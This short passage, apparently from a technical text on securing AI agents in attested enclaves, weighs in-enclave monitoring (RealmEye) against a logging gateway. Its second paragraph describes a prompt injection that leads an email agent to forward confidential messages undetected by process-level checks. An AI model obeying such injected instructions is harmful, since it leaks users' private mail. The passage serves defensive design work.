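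Monitoring inside the protected boundary is a reasonable compromise. Attestation can show the customer which monitor is running, and the customer can inspect its code to see what it reports. RealmEye's full scan reveals very little, but it reports only to the Realm's owner, which doesn't help the provider if the owner is misusing the agent. A provider could require customers to run a monitor that also sends the provider a warning code, and customers could examine the monitor before agreeing.

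RealmEye's checks would also miss an agent that misbehaves without any malware. If a prompt injection causes the email agent to forward confidential messages, the process list and function table still look normal. A gateway like the one in the MICA example has a better chance of catching this, because every outgoing message passes through it. It could block unusual recipients and record each action in a log protected by a counter, so that the host couldn't restore an older log without being detected. The gateway has to read the agent's mail to do this, so its code needs as much scrutiny as the agent's.
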